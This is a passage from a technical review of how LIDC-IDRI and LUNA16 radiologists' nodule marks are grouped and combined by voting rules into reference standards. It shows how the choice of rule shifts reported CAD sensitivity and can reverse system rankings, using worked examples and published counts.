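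Of the 350 new marks, 191 were for non-nodules and 149 for micronodules, neither of which detection benchmarks count as nodules. Only 10 were for nodules of 3 mm or more. Some of the new non-nodule marks may not reflect a new decision by a radiologist. McNitt-Gray and colleagues show one of the annotation programs listing non-nodules as already approved when the unblinded read began.

The nodule marks changed much less. Readers had made 143 of the 158 final nodule marks during the blinded read. The other 15 were the 10 additions and five marks that readers moved from another category. Readers also withdrew 21 nodule marks, usually by reclassifying the lesion as a micronodule or a non-nodule. Reader E made 15 of those withdrawals, so at least half of the 12 lesions that dropped out of the nodule count did so because of Reader E alone.

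The readers probably disagreed mostly about what a lesion was, or how large it was. If all four had marked each of the 71 lesions as a nodule, there would have been 284 marks, but 120 of these were missing after the blinded read. The readers added only 15 of them after seeing their colleagues' marks. If most of the missing marks had been oversights, they should have added many more. This evidence is indirect, because marks alone do not show whether a reader overlooked a lesion or rejected it.

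Mean kappa for pairs of readers rose from 0.25 before the second read to 0.39 after it. The lowest values before the second read were for reader C paired with D (0.05) and with E (0.08). Reader C had marked 126 micronodules, while no other reader had marked more than 45. The largest rise, from 0.20 to 0.65, was for readers A and C, who both ended up marking about 90% of the lesions in their scans.

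Kappa fell for two pairs of readers, from 0.36 to 0.25 for A and B and from 0.38 to 0.29 for B and E. Readers A and E had adopted many of their colleagues' marks while B had adopted very few, so sharing the marks increased their disagreement with B. The kappas cover every lesion on the list, most of which were micronodules or non-nodules, so the rise in mean kappa gives little information about agreement on nodules of 3 mm or more.

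### Better judgement or conformity?

The two reads resemble the Delphi procedure, in which experts give their opinions separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Armato and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with this procedure than when they worked alone or discussed the case. Nobody had yet tested it as a way to draw up a reference standard. Armato and colleagues could not tell whether accuracy improved in their own study, because they had no pathology results for any of the lesions. Agreement can rise because readers correct mistakes or because they defer to one another.

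Anonymous marks prevented readers from deferring to a particular senior colleague, but readers could still see how many others had marked a lesion. The clearest sign of deference comes from 29 lesions that only one reader had marked in the blinded read. In the second read, that reader saw that nobody else had marked the lesion and removed the mark, while at least one colleague saw the original mark and added their own. They worked separately, so neither knew that the other was changing their mind. In one case, the first reader withdrew a nodule mark and a colleague added a non-nodule mark, so the lesion still had one mark but in a different category.

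Armato and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation for withdrawn marks in general. They think the reader had usually reconsidered what the lesion was. For example, a reader might decide on a second look that a micronodule was calcified and therefore clearly benign, and the instructions were to leave such micronodules unmarked.

Some changes might also have happened without colleagues' influence, since a radiologist who rereads a scan alone can mark different nodules, as the LUCQUE radiologist did. In the LIDC study, no group reread the scans without seeing their colleagues' marks, so the effect of a second look cannot be separated from the effect of other people's opinions. However, LIDC readers could see their own earlier marks, which probably made accidental changes less common.

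Whatever made readers change their marks, the unblinded read had a limited effect on nodules of 3 mm or more. Readers had already made more than 90% of their final nodule marks in the blinded read. Of the 27 lesions that all four readers finally called nodules, 23 had received four nodule marks in the blinded read. Conformity could have had a larger effect on doubtful lesions. Of the 29 lesions with a single nodule mark in the blinded read, 12 ended with none and 17 with at least one.

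### Checking for marking errors

Some apparent disagreements were mistakes in using the mouse or the software. In a second 2007 paper, Armato and colleagues describe a check of the final marks on 100 scans. One investigator checked more than 2,400 marks on 829 nodules of either size for seven kinds of possible error. Each doubtful case went back to the radiologist responsible, who could correct it or confirm that it was intentional.

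| Possible error | Cases |
|---|---|
| One reader marked the same nodule twice | 28 |
| Three readers marked a nodule of 3 mm or more and the fourth left no mark | 21 |
| A stray mark lay outside the lungs or on no visible structure | 16 |
| One reader put the same lesion in two categories | 14 |
| The category did not fit the lesion's size | 14 |
| An outline had a gap, such as a skipped slice | 12 |
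| The software recorded one nodule as several | 0 |

The 105 cases came from 45 of the 100 scans, and the radiologists corrected 101 of the cases. In the remaining four, the fourth reader had left the lesion unmarked on purpose. In the other 17 cases where the fourth mark was missing, the omission was a mistake. For example, a reader might have outlined the nodule but forgotten to save the outline.

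The check was more likely to raise agreement than lower it, because the investigator questioned a reader who had left out a nodule that the other three had marked, but not a reader who alone had marked one. Armato and colleagues acknowledge that such a query could look like second-guessing, and the radiologist may feel some pressure to add the mark. The corrections also removed 21 lesions from the list of nodules, but all had been marked as under 3 mm.

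The 30-scan study does not describe a similar check, so its counts may include some accidental errors. A missing fourth mark could have affected at most three lesions, because only three had exactly three nodule marks after the unblinded read.

The consortium later extended the check to the whole database and found possible errors in 449 of 1,018 scans. The radiologist had intended the mark in question in only 25 of those scans.

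### The full database

Two more academic centres and eight imaging companies joined the project through the Image Database Resource Initiative, the "IDRI" in LIDC-IDRI. The finished database has 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients. Twelve radiologists from the original five institutions marked the scans, and researchers still use their marks. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* (2026), for example, takes its nodule outlines from them.

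The LIDC database contains 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more. All four radiologists gave this label to 928 of the lesions (35%), two or three gave it to 964 (36%), and only one gave it to 777 (29%).

Full agreement was lower than the 46% in the first 30 scans. Chance could explain the difference, because the 46% is based on only 59 lesions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 58%. The change in readers may also have contributed. The first five readers were the most senior thoracic radiologists at their institutions, and they later trained colleagues to share the work. In their 2011 paper, Armato and colleagues add that readers' use of the categories may have drifted over the years. Some readers, for example, put non-nodule marks on lesions that were clearly smaller than 3 mm.

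The full database also shows how much of the disagreement was about size. In the 30-scan study, Armato and colleagues removed the effect of the 3 mm limit by pooling nodules and micronodules. Full agreement fell, and they concluded that readers must also disagree for other reasons. But pooling added many lesions that no reader had measured at 3 mm or more, and readers may find these harder to agree on.

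The 2011 paper also makes a fairer comparison by relaxing the size rule for the same 2,669 lesions, each marked by at least one reader as a nodule of 3 mm or more. All four readers marked 928 of these lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but they marked 1,547 (58%) as nodules of either size. The readers therefore differed only over whether the nodule reached 3 mm for 619 lesions, or 36% of the 1,741 that lacked full agreement under the original rule. For the other 1,122, at least one reader marked a non-nodule or nothing. Size may have mattered for some of these too, since a reader who thought a lesion was under 3 mm and clearly benign would have left it unmarked.

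The readers had seen one another's marks, so the number who accepted a nodule is not a count of independent opinions. When only one reader marked a lesion as a nodule, Armato and colleagues presume that the other three looked at it and decided that it was not one, rather than that they failed to detect it.

The counts support this presumption for about half of such lesions. Of the 7,371 lesions that at least one reader called a nodule of either size, 1,481 were called a nodule by only one reader. In 737 of these, at least one other reader had marked a non-nodule at the same place and so had seen the lesion. No other reader marked the remaining 744. Some of those omissions may have been mistakes, as were most of the missing fourth marks that the error check found. But the check did not cover lesions that only one reader had marked.

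## How readers' marks are combined into a reference standard

The LIDC files contain each radiologist's marks, but a benchmark needs a single list of nodules. Its organisers therefore group the marks that refer to the same lesion, then decide how many readers must have marked a lesion for it to count. The grouping affects the vote because two marks count as two votes for one lesion only if they are grouped together.

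### Which marks belong to the same lesion

Readers seldom put the centre of a nodule at the same point, and one reader may outline a single lesion where another sees two. In Armato and colleagues' study of the first 30 LIDC scans, one investigator therefore grouped the marks by eye. The investigator viewed each scan with the four readers' marks in different colours, scrolled through the slices and judged whether the marked lesions were continuous in three dimensions. The blinded marks were grouped first, and the groups were then checked against the unblinded marks.

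Someone looking at the scan can see when two neighbouring marks lie on separate nodules, and can hide the marks to examine the tissue underneath. But the judgement is subjective. If two readers outline different parts of an irregular opacity, one investigator might record a single lesion with two votes, and another might record two lesions with one vote each.

LUNA16's 888 scans carried 36,378 marks of all categories, and its organisers used a rule that a computer could apply. Setio and colleagues merged marks from different readers if the distance between their centres was less than the sum of their radii. For marks with diameters *d*₁ and *d*₂, the condition is:

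distance < (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

For perfect spheres, this means the two marks overlap. The organisers then averaged the positions and diameters of the merged marks. An overlap test on the outlines, like the one Topalis and colleagues used, does not require nodules to be round.

Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, used a simpler rule, grouping LIDC marks with a fixed radius of 15 mm for every nodule. The table applies this rule and LUNA16's to three invented cases, with all distances measured between centres.

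| Marks on the scan | LUNA16's rule | Fixed 15 mm radius |
|---|---|---|
| Four readers mark one 3 mm nodule. Two of them place the centre one 2.5 mm slice higher than the others do, and 1.7 mm to the side. | Two lesions with two readers each | One lesion with four readers |
| Two 5 mm nodules lie 12 mm apart. Two readers mark only the left one, and two mark only the right one. | Two lesions with two readers each | One lesion with four readers |
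| Two 6 mm nodules lie 8 mm apart. Three readers mark each separately, and the fourth outlines both as one 14 mm lesion. | One lesion with four readers | One lesion with four readers |

In the top row, the two pairs of marks are 3.02 mm apart, more than the 3 mm sum of their radii, so LUNA16's rule splits the nodule. Each half has only two of the three votes that LUNA16 requires, so the reference standard omits a nodule that all four readers found. Small nodules on thick slices are most prone to this error, because their radii allow only small differences in position.

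The fixed radius causes the opposite error in the middle row. No nodule there has more than two votes, but the list includes one that appears to have full agreement.

The bottom row shows the result if two marks can join a group through a third mark that is close to both. The fourth reader's large outline then links all seven marks. Averaging them gives a single nodule 7.1 mm across, centred in the gap between the two real ones. To count as a hit under LUNA16's rule, a mark must fall within 3.6 mm of that centre, but the real nodules are each 4 mm away. A CAD system that marked both of them perfectly would be scored as having one miss and two false positives.

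LUNA16's published counts suggest that the merging rule rarely fused two nodules that the same reader had marked separately. Subtracting the marks for small nodules and non-nodules from the total leaves 5,865 marks for nodules of at least 3 mm. The merged list has 2,290 lesions marked by at least one reader, 1,602 by at least two, 1,186 by at least three and 777 by all four. Adding these four numbers counts each lesion once for every reader who marked it, and gives 5,855. If such fusions had been common, the number of marks would exceed this sum by much more than ten. The comparison cannot show whether the rule split single nodules or fused separate nodules marked by different readers.

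Soliman required all four readers to agree and counted 408 nodules in 154 scans, or 2.6 per scan, compared with 0.9 per scan in LUNA16 at the same level of agreement. Part of the gap probably comes from nodules under 3 mm, which LIDC readers marked with a single point. Soliman left nodules with no measurable diameter out of his analysis by size, and its totals imply there were 100. The remaining 308 still amount to two per scan. His 154 scans may have contained more nodules than average, but the wide radius could also have combined marks on separate lesions, so that they counted as one nodule marked by all four readers.

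*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) used the same voting rule as LUNA16, accepting nodules marked by at least three of four readers, but found many more nodules per scan. It counted 126 in 21 scans, or six per scan, compared with 1.3 in LUNA16. Because the study included so few scans, patient selection could account for much of the difference. Even so, the voting rule evidently does not completely specify a reference standard.

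Both of Soliman's studies also counted a detection as a hit if it came within 15 mm of a nodule's centre. *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes this distance to LUNA16, but LUNA16 uses each nodule's radius, which reaches 15 mm only for the largest nodules. For a nodule 5 mm in diameter, the 15 mm limit covers 216 times the volume that LUNA16's rule does. The studies' sensitivities are therefore not comparable with LUNA16 scores.

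Researchers can also group the outlines with pylidc, a Python library for working with LIDC data. *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection* did this and kept the groups that contained at least three radiologists' outlines. It then counted a point as part of the nodule if at least half of the outlines included it. When four radiologists had outlined a nodule, two outlines were therefore enough to include a point, although the nodule itself needed three to be kept.

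### Any reader, all readers or a majority

Once the marks are grouped, the simplest rules are to accept a lesion if any reader marked it, if all readers did, or if more than half did. The choice depends partly on which error the researchers most want to avoid.

In *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system*, two radiologists with 22 and 17 years of experience read the test scans, and the researchers accepted any nodule that at least one of them had marked, so as not to omit any. Miller, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2004), in *Gold standards and expert panels*, required all three members of their panel to agree that a finding called for action. LUNA16's organisers accepted a nodule if a majority of the readers had marked it.

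A worked example shows what each rule does to the list. Suppose that some scans contain 100 real nodules and 200 look-alikes, such as vessels and scars. Each reader marks a real nodule with probability 0.7 and a look-alike with probability 0.05, independently of the other readers. The chance that a real nodule gets onto the list is then:

- 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if either of two readers is enough
- 0.7² = 0.49 if both of two readers must mark it
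- 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784 if two of three readers must mark it

The same formulas with 0.05 in place of 0.7 give the chance for a look-alike. The last two columns of the table show the scores of a perfect reader, who marks the 100 real nodules and nothing else, when any mark not on the list counts as a false positive.

| Rule | Real nodules on the list | Look-alikes on the list | Total | Perfect reader's sensitivity | Perfect reader's false positives |
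|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 91.0 | 19.5 | 110.5 | 82.4% | 9.0 |
| Both of two | 49.0 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 99.0% | 51.0 |
| Any of three | 97.3 | 28.5 | 125.8 | 77.3% | 2.7 |
| Two of three | 78.4 | 1.5 | 79.9 | 98.2% | 21.6 |
| All three | 34.3 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 99.9% | 65.7 |
| Three of four | 65.2 | 0.1 | 65.3 | 99.9% | 34.8 |

The perfect reader makes no mistakes but never gets a perfect score. If either of two readers can add a lesion to the reference list, the list includes about 20 look-alikes, and the perfect reader loses sensitivity for not marking them. If both must agree, nearly everything on the list is real, but half of the real nodules are missing, so the perfect reader's marks on them count as 51 false positives.

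Adding a third reader makes the any-reader list longer and the all-reader list shorter, so neither list stabilizes as the panel grows. A majority rule with three readers works better than either rule with two, because it keeps 78 of the real nodules and admits only one or two look-alikes.

However, a majority of four is stricter than a majority of three, since it requires three votes instead of two. In this example, adding a fourth reader removes 13 real nodules but only one look-alike from the list. A benchmark that moved from three readers to four and still called its rule "majority" would have a noticeably shorter list.

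An additional reader can also settle disagreements. In *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), two readers marked nodules on each scan, and the researchers paired their marks. An adjudicator then confirmed or rejected each disputed nodule. The researchers modelled their annotation protocol on the LIDC's, which had no adjudicator.

If the adjudicator accepted disputed lesions at the same rates at which the other readers marked lesions in the worked example, the result would equal a two-of-three vote. But one of the readers has already pointed out the lesion, so the adjudicator doesn't have to find it. Suppose this raises the chance of acceptance to 0.9 for a disputed real nodule and 0.3 for a disputed look-alike. The list would then hold about 87 real nodules and six look-alikes. The nine real nodules that both readers missed would never reach the adjudicator.

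All these rules give every panel member the same weight. Latent class analysis instead estimates statistically how reliable each reader is and weights their marks accordingly.

### Radiologists scored against other radiologists

Real panels disagree in less orderly ways than the readers in the example. Armato and other LIDC researchers measured the effect by using some radiologists as the panel and scoring others against it. Four thoracic radiologists independently marked nodules of at least 3 mm on 25 scans. In early results that Armato presented at a conference, the researchers built reference standards from different pairs of readers and tested the other two readers against each standard (Diagnostic Imaging, 2007). The full study, published in 2009, added panels of three and tested the fourth radiologist against them.

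The reference standards contained between 15 and 89 nodules, with a mean of 49.8 and a standard deviation of 25.6. The researchers averaged the scores for each way of forming a panel, and these averages ranged from 51.0% to 83.2% for sensitivity and from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan for false positives. Individual scores must have varied at least as much.

The same marks could produce a sensitivity of either 51.0% or 83.2%, depending on the list of nodules they are scored against. Over 25 scans, the lowest and highest false positive rates come to about 8 and 35 marks. On a list of 15 nodules, a sensitivity of 83.2% means about 12 hits, and adding 35 false positives gives 47 marks. On a list of 89, a sensitivity of 51.0% means about 45 hits, and adding eight false positives gives 53. A radiologist who made roughly 50 marks would therefore fit both extremes. This check is rough because it combines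 averages with the shortest and longest single lists and assumes that the highest sensitivity went with the most false positives. The worked example gives a reason to expect that pairing, since the nodules on a short list are easier to hit and more marks are left without a match.

The independent readers in the example would not have produced such a wide range of sensitivity. Another reader with the same habits would have a sensitivity of 59% on the either-of-two list and 69% on the both-of-two list. The range widens if some nodules are easier to find than others. Suppose that each reader marks 50 of the real nodules with probability 0.95 and the other 50 with probability 0.45, so that the average is still 0.7. The both-of-two list then contains about 45 easy nodules and 10 hard ones, because two readers seldom both find a hard one. Another reader with these habits would have a sensitivity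 of 85% on this list and 61% on the either-of-two list.

This second version is closer to how radiologists behave, since the findings of Rubin's three readers overlapped much more than they would have by chance. A strict rule therefore selects the nodules that almost everyone can see, and high sensitivity on those nodules is weak evidence that a system can detect the others.

Adding readers does not solve this problem under a majority rule. A hard nodule that each reader marks with probability 0.45 has a 43% chance of being marked by at least two of three readers and a 41% chance of being marked by at least three of five. A larger panel makes the vote more predictable, so it more reliably excludes nodules that most radiologists leave unmarked.

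Armato told Diagnostic Imaging that "what we as CAD researchers consider truth is not necessarily 'the' truth". He expected the variation to affect the reported performance of CAD systems, and thought it could matter for regulatory approval as well as research. The LIDC designed its two-phase reading process to produce a more robust reference standard, but this study did not test that process.

### Whether the rule changes which method wins

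A developer comparing two systems may not mind that a change of panel changes both scores, as long as the scores rise or fall together. Two early studies reached opposite results on whether they do.

Dodd and colleagues describe a study in which Revesz and colleagues compared three methods of plain chest imaging, using four definitions of the truth that included a majority vote and a consensus of the readers. Depending on the definition, any of the three methods could outperform the other two, generally by a statistically significant margin. Dodd and colleagues noted that researchers had treated this result as a warning for several decades but had not widely investigated how far it applied elsewhere.

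Miller and colleagues had fifteen readers interpret 90 CT cases for lung nodules, with and without CAD. They compared the two conditions using the unanimous opinion of three experienced panelists as the truth, then repeated the analysis with other definitions of truth. The results for both conditions changed by similar amounts, so the comparison between them held.

Miller's study design may have helped, because both conditions involved CT scans and radiologists, so a disputed nodule would often have affected both results in the same way. Two CAD systems may have less in common, particularly if one is better at finding conspicuous nodules and the other at finding faint ones.

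The 50 easy and 50 hard nodules from the example above can illustrate this. System X finds 48 of the easy nodules and 10 of the hard ones, while system Y finds 42 easy and 25 hard. Neither marks any look-alikes. Assuming that each system's chance of finding a nodule depends only on whether it is easy or hard, their sensitivities would be:

| Reference standard | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
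| Both of two readers | 81% | 77% |
| Either of two readers | 53% | 57% |

System Y finds 67 of the 100 real nodules and system X finds 58, yet X scores higher under the stricter rule. This happens because the rule changes the mix of easy and hard nodules, which averages across the whole list don't show. Dodd and colleagues suggested a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers repeat the comparison under different definitions of truth. This takes little extra work if a benchmark publishes every reader's marks, because the systems don't have to process the scans again.

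### Uncertainty about the panel

Researchers choose the voting rule and can state it and vary it on purpose, but the panel is more like a sample, since other radiologists could have read the same scans.

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this variation between panels. Dodd and colleagues warned that results have extra uncertainty when a panel's opinion is treated as known truth, and that the available software made no allowance for it. This applies even when a CAD system is only supposed to find what a panel would consider worth following up, because the panel's opinion is then the right target but still varies from panel to panel.

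They suggested resampling the panel as a possible remedy, although they knew of no published method. It would extend the bootstrap that researchers already use for scans. Dodd and colleagues explain that a bootstrap should imitate the process that produced the data, which is why researchers redraw whole patients instead of separate regions of the lung. If the panel is also a sample, the same principle calls for redrawing its members:

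1. Draw scans as in an ordinary bootstrap.
2. Draw a new panel at random from the available readers.
3. Rebuild the list of nodules from the new panel's marks, using the same grouping and voting rules.
4. Score the CAD system on the new list.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms an interval that reflects the choice of both readers and patients.

Miller and colleagues published an analysis of this kind a month after Dodd's paper. They built new panels by picking one, two or three of their panelists at random, and the result of their comparison of reading with and without CAD again held. But three panelists can form only seven panels: three individuals, three pairs and the full group. The analysis therefore covered only differences among those three people, who may have been more or less alike than radiologists in general.

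Small panels cause a further problem if the draw can pick the same reader more than once. Three draws from three readers produce three different people only 22% of the time. In the other draws, the "all three must agree" rule requires marks from only two people, or from only one. With the independent readers from the worked example, the redrawn lists would contain an average of 48 real nodules, compared with 34 on a true three-reader list. The resulting interval would describe a more lenient rule than the one the benchmark uses. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a panel of different people from a larger pool, as Armato's group did when it formed pairs and trios from four readers.

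The public LIDC data are poorly suited to resampling because the readers are anonymous and had seen one another's marks. A reader who marks many doubtful spots probably does so on every scan, but researchers cannot follow an anonymous reader from scan to scan. They would have to redraw the readings separately for each scan, which would let such habits average out. The anonymity and the sharing of marks would probably both make the interval too narrow.

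## How many readers must agree, and what that does to sensitivity

In LUNA16's scans, all four radiologists agreed on only a third of the lesions that at least one of them called a nodule. The length of the reference list therefore depends heavily on how many radiologists the organisers require to agree. Setio and colleagues published the number of nodules identified by at least one, two, three and four radiologists. The number identified by exactly two, for example, is the total for at least two minus the total for at least three.

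| Votes | Nodules with exactly this many votes | Nodules with at least this many votes |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 777 | 777 |
| Three | 409 | 1,186 |
| Two | 416 | 1,602 |
| One | 688 | 2,290 |

The loosest rule gives a list almost three times as long as the strictest. Unanimous nodules and nodules with a single vote are both more common than those in between. (By coincidence, 777 is also the number of lesions with only one vote in the full LIDC-IDRI database.)

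### Why three of four became the usual rule

Before LUNA16, researchers had not settled on how many radiologists must mark a nodule for it to count. Setio and colleagues list 13 published systems that developers tested on LIDC-IDRI scans without using LUNA16's list of 1,186 nodules. Five of the tests counted a nodule if at least one radiologist marked it, two required two radiologists, three required three and three required all four.

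In *Computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules*, Jacobs, van Rikxoort and colleagues (2015) also applied the strictest rule when they tested three CAD systems on the 888 scans that LUNA16 later used. Several of these researchers later helped organise LUNA16, which lowered the requirement from four votes to three. This added 409 nodules to the list, an increase of 53%.

Setio and colleagues justify the new threshold only briefly, arguing that software should detect any nodule that most of the radiologists had marked. They left the 1,104 nodules with one or two votes out of the score, partly because this "alleviates the problem of disagreement" about what a nodule is. The threshold thus separates required findings from optional ones, a distinction that came from the earlier ANODE09 competition.

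LUNA16 supplied the scans, the nodule list, the scoring script and a public leaderboard, so a team that wanted to compare its system with others had good reason to adopt the three-vote rule too. In *3D G-CNNs for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Winkels and Cohen (2018) called LUNA16's evaluation method the "de facto standard". They describe the method as also excluding nodules with benign features such as calcification, which Setio and colleagues do not mention. Two papers that follow "the LUNA16 protocol" may therefore use slightly different lists.

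Researchers have also used majority rules on other scans. In *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system*, two readers had to agree on a nodule, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers excluded from the score any nodule that only one reader had found, much as LUNA16 does.

### Sensitivity as a weighted average

A system's sensitivity under any of these rules is an average of its detection rates at the different vote counts. Let *n*ⱼ be the number of nodules with exactly *j* votes, and *p*ⱼ the share of them that the system finds. If a nodule needs at least *k* votes, sensitivity is:

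*S*ₖ = (*n*ₖ*p*ₖ + … + *n*₄*p*₄) / (*n*ₖ + … + *n*₄)

Sensitivity is the number of listed nodules a system finds divided by the total number on the list. Under LUNA16's three-vote rule, 65.5% of the listed nodules are unanimous and 34.5% have three votes. A system that finds 95% of the unanimous nodules and 80% of the three-vote nodules has a sensitivity of 0.655 × 95 + 0.345 × 80, or 89.8%.

Lowering the number of radiologists who must agree adds nodules to the benchmark. Sensitivity falls if the system detects a smaller share of the added nodules than of the original ones. It usually does, because nodules that some radiologists left unmarked also tend to be harder for software to detect.

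Nobody can calculate the detection rate for each level of agreement from a single published score. Suppose a system finds 90% of LUNA16's 1,186 nodules, or about 1,067. At most 409 of those can be three-vote nodules, so it must have found at least 658 of the 777 unanimous ones. Its sensitivity on unanimous nodules could be anywhere from 85% to 100%. On the list of 2,290, which adds nodules with one or two votes, its sensitivity could range from 47%, if it found none of the added nodules, to 95%, if it found them all.

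The same formula gives the sensitivity of an average LIDC reader. Three of the four readers marked each three-vote nodule, so the average reader's detection rate for that group is 75%. The rate is 100% for unanimous nodules, 50% for two-vote nodules and 25% for one-vote nodules. With LUNA16's counts, the average reader's sensitivity is 100% on the strictest list, 91.4% and 80.6% on the next two, and 63.9% on the loosest. These figures overstate the readers' sensitivity because their own votes determined the lists and they had seen one another's marks. Even so, an experienced radiologist would miss more than a third of the nodules on the loosest list, so a CAD system with 64% sensitivity on that list would not necessarily be poor.

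### Two systems that change places

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, produce the same number of false positives per scan. System A is very good at finding nodules that all the radiologists marked but weak on disputed ones, while system B performs more evenly across the two groups.

| Votes | System A finds | System B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 95% | 90% |
| Three | 80% | 85% |
| Two | 45% | 70% |
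| One | 30% | 60% |

Applying these rates to LUNA16's counts gives the following scores:

| Votes required | Nodules on the list | A: nodules found | A: sensitivity | B: nodules found | B: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 777 | 738 | 95.0% | 699 | 90.0% |
| At least three | 1,186 | 1,065 | 89.8% | 1,047 | 88.3% |
| At least two | 1,602 | 1,253 | 78.2% | 1,338 | 83.5% |
| At least one | 2,290 | 1,459 | 63.7% | 1,751 | 76.5% |

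A has higher sensitivity than B under the two stricter rules, and lower sensitivity under the two looser ones. Moving from the strictest rule to the loosest lowers A's sensitivity by 31 percentage points and B's by less than 14.

Under LUNA16's rule, A leads B by only 18 of 1,186 nodules. A's sensitivity is five percentage points higher than B's for unanimous nodules and five points lower for three-vote nodules, so A leads only because the scans contain more unanimous nodules than three-vote ones. A 95% confidence interval for either system's overall sensitivity would extend nearly two points each way, so B could easily win on another sample of patients. On the loosest list, B leads by 292 nodules.

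If one system has the higher detection rate at every vote count, it also has the higher average under every rule, so the ranking cannot reverse. This may be why Miller and colleagues reached the same conclusion about reading with and without CAD under several definitions of truth. If CAD helped readers with both obvious and disputed nodules, changing the rule would not have altered that conclusion.

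When Setio and colleagues wrote their paper on LUNA16, ZNET was the leading complete system, with a seven-point score of 0.811, just ahead of the company Aidence's system at 0.807. ZNET scored higher on solid nodules (0.836 against 0.819), but Aidence scored higher on part-solid nodules (0.776 against 0.735) and non-solid ones (0.730 against 0.663). LUNA16's list had only 64 non-solid nodules. If the two systems kept the same scores for each type, about 60 more non-solid nodules would have put Aidence ahead.

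A two-vote rule would have added 416 nodules. Setio and colleagues do not say how many of those were non-solid, but non-solid nodules are faint and some readers would probably miss them. The training data may also have favoured ZNET, whose developers trained it on LUNA16's own list. Aidence trained its system on National Lung Screening Trial scans annotated by its own radiologists, and used LUNA16 only for testing.

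### Tests on real systems

The results of Jacobs and colleagues can be used to score one real system under all four rules. Herakles, a commercial prototype and the best of the three systems they tested, found 636 of the 777 unanimous nodules. They also counted 254 of its marks on nodules with three votes, 208 on those with two and 219 on those with one. Dividing these numbers by LUNA16's nodule counts gives a detection rate for each group.

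| Votes | Herakles's detection rate | Herakles's sensitivity if a nodule needs at least this many votes | Average LIDC reader's sensitivity under the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 82% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Three | 62% | 75.0% | 91.4% |
| Two | 50% | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| One | 32% | 57.5% | 63.9% |

The calculation assumes that Herakles put at most one mark on each disputed nodule. If it marked some of them twice, its true rates in the lower three rows would be somewhat lower. The scans are the same as LUNA16's, and both teams counted 777 unanimous nodules, so they probably grouped the readers' marks the same way.

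The fewer readers had marked a nodule, the less often Herakles detected it, and its sensitivity was 24 points lower under the loosest rule than under the strictest. Herakles trailed the average reader by 18 points on the strictest list but by only 6 on the loosest. Much of that difference arises because the strictest list contains only nodules that every reader marked, which gives each reader a perfect score.

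A newer test gives a similar result for a neural network. Soliman used 154 LIDC-IDRI scans to test a network trained on LUNA16. When a nodule needed at least three votes to count, the network's sensitivity was 78.2%. When he counted only nodules with four votes, the same detections gave a sensitivity of 84.8% (346 of 408). He attributes the increase to the stricter rule. If his nodules had the same mix of votes as LUNA16's, the network would have found about 66% of those with exactly three votes, close to the 62% for Herakles. But his mix may be different, because he grouped the readers' marks with a much wider radius.

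The network was trained on LUNA16, which comes from the same database, so some of the 154 scans may have been used for training. That would raise both sensitivities. Three-vote and four-vote nodules are both positive examples in LUNA16, with no distinction between them, so the training labels probably do not explain the gap of 6.6 points. Nodules with one or two votes are not positive examples, so a network trained on LUNA16 might do worse on those than Soliman's comparison suggests.

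In Soliman's pilot study of 21 scans, the same network found 57 of 126 nodules (45.2%) with the same three-vote rule, confidence threshold and matching distance. That is 33 points lower than on the other set of scans, a difference five times as large as that between the two voting rules. The pilot sample is small, and the network found no nodules in two of the scans. The comparison between three and four votes is more trustworthy because it used the same scans and detections for both.

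Systems have scored much lower when the reference standard requires only one radiologist's vote. LNDb's *Challenge Overview* describes a competition, based on 294 scans from a hospital in Porto, that counted a finding as a nodule if any radiologist had called it one. At one false positive per scan, every entry found fewer than 40% of the nodules with at least one vote and fewer than 70% of those with at least two.

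The gap of about 30 points is much larger than the 11-point gap for Herakles between the same two rules, and agreement is probably not the only reason. Some LNDb scans had only one reader, so their nodules could not get a second vote, and the two-vote figure must come from a smaller set of scans. The list also included nodules under 3 mm, which are harder to find and which radiologists often disagree about.

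### Why results from different papers do not show the effect

Comparing published scores may not reliably show the effect of the voting rule. Setio and colleagues tabulate 16 results on LIDC-IDRI scans, including their own combination of LUNA16 entries. For papers that give sensitivity at two false positive rates, the summary below uses the higher rate.

| Votes required | Results | Scans tested | Sensitivity | False positives per scan |
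|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5 | 58 to 243 | 80.0% to 97.0% | 2.3 to 6.1 |
| At least two | 2 | 69 and 949 | 80.0% in both | 3.0 and 8.0 |
| At least three | 6 | 85 to 888 | 75.0% to 98.2% | 2.0 to 7.4 |
| Four | 3 | 125 to 360 | 71.0% to 87.5% | 4.0 to 6.5 |

The table shows no trend toward higher sensitivity under stricter rules, although a stricter rule should raise it. The lowest sensitivity in the table came from a test that required all four votes. Choi and Choi (2013) accepted nodules with a single vote and reported a sensitivity of 95.3% on 58 scans, at 2.3 false positives per scan. Riccardi and colleagues (2011) required all four votes and reported 71.0% on 154 scans at 6.5 false positives per scan, and only 60.0% at 2.5, which is close to Choi and Choi's rate. Taken at face value, these two results suggest that disputed nodules are easier to find than unanimous ones, the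 opposite of what happened with Herakles.

Differences between the systems could easily account for this. Two of the papers that required three votes used nearly the same nodules, but their sensitivities at four false positives per scan differed by almost 15 points. Van Ginneken and colleagues (2015) reported 76.0% for 1,147 nodules, and Dou and colleagues (2016) reported 90.7% for 1,186. The three systems tested on unanimous nodules also differ from one another by more than 16 points.

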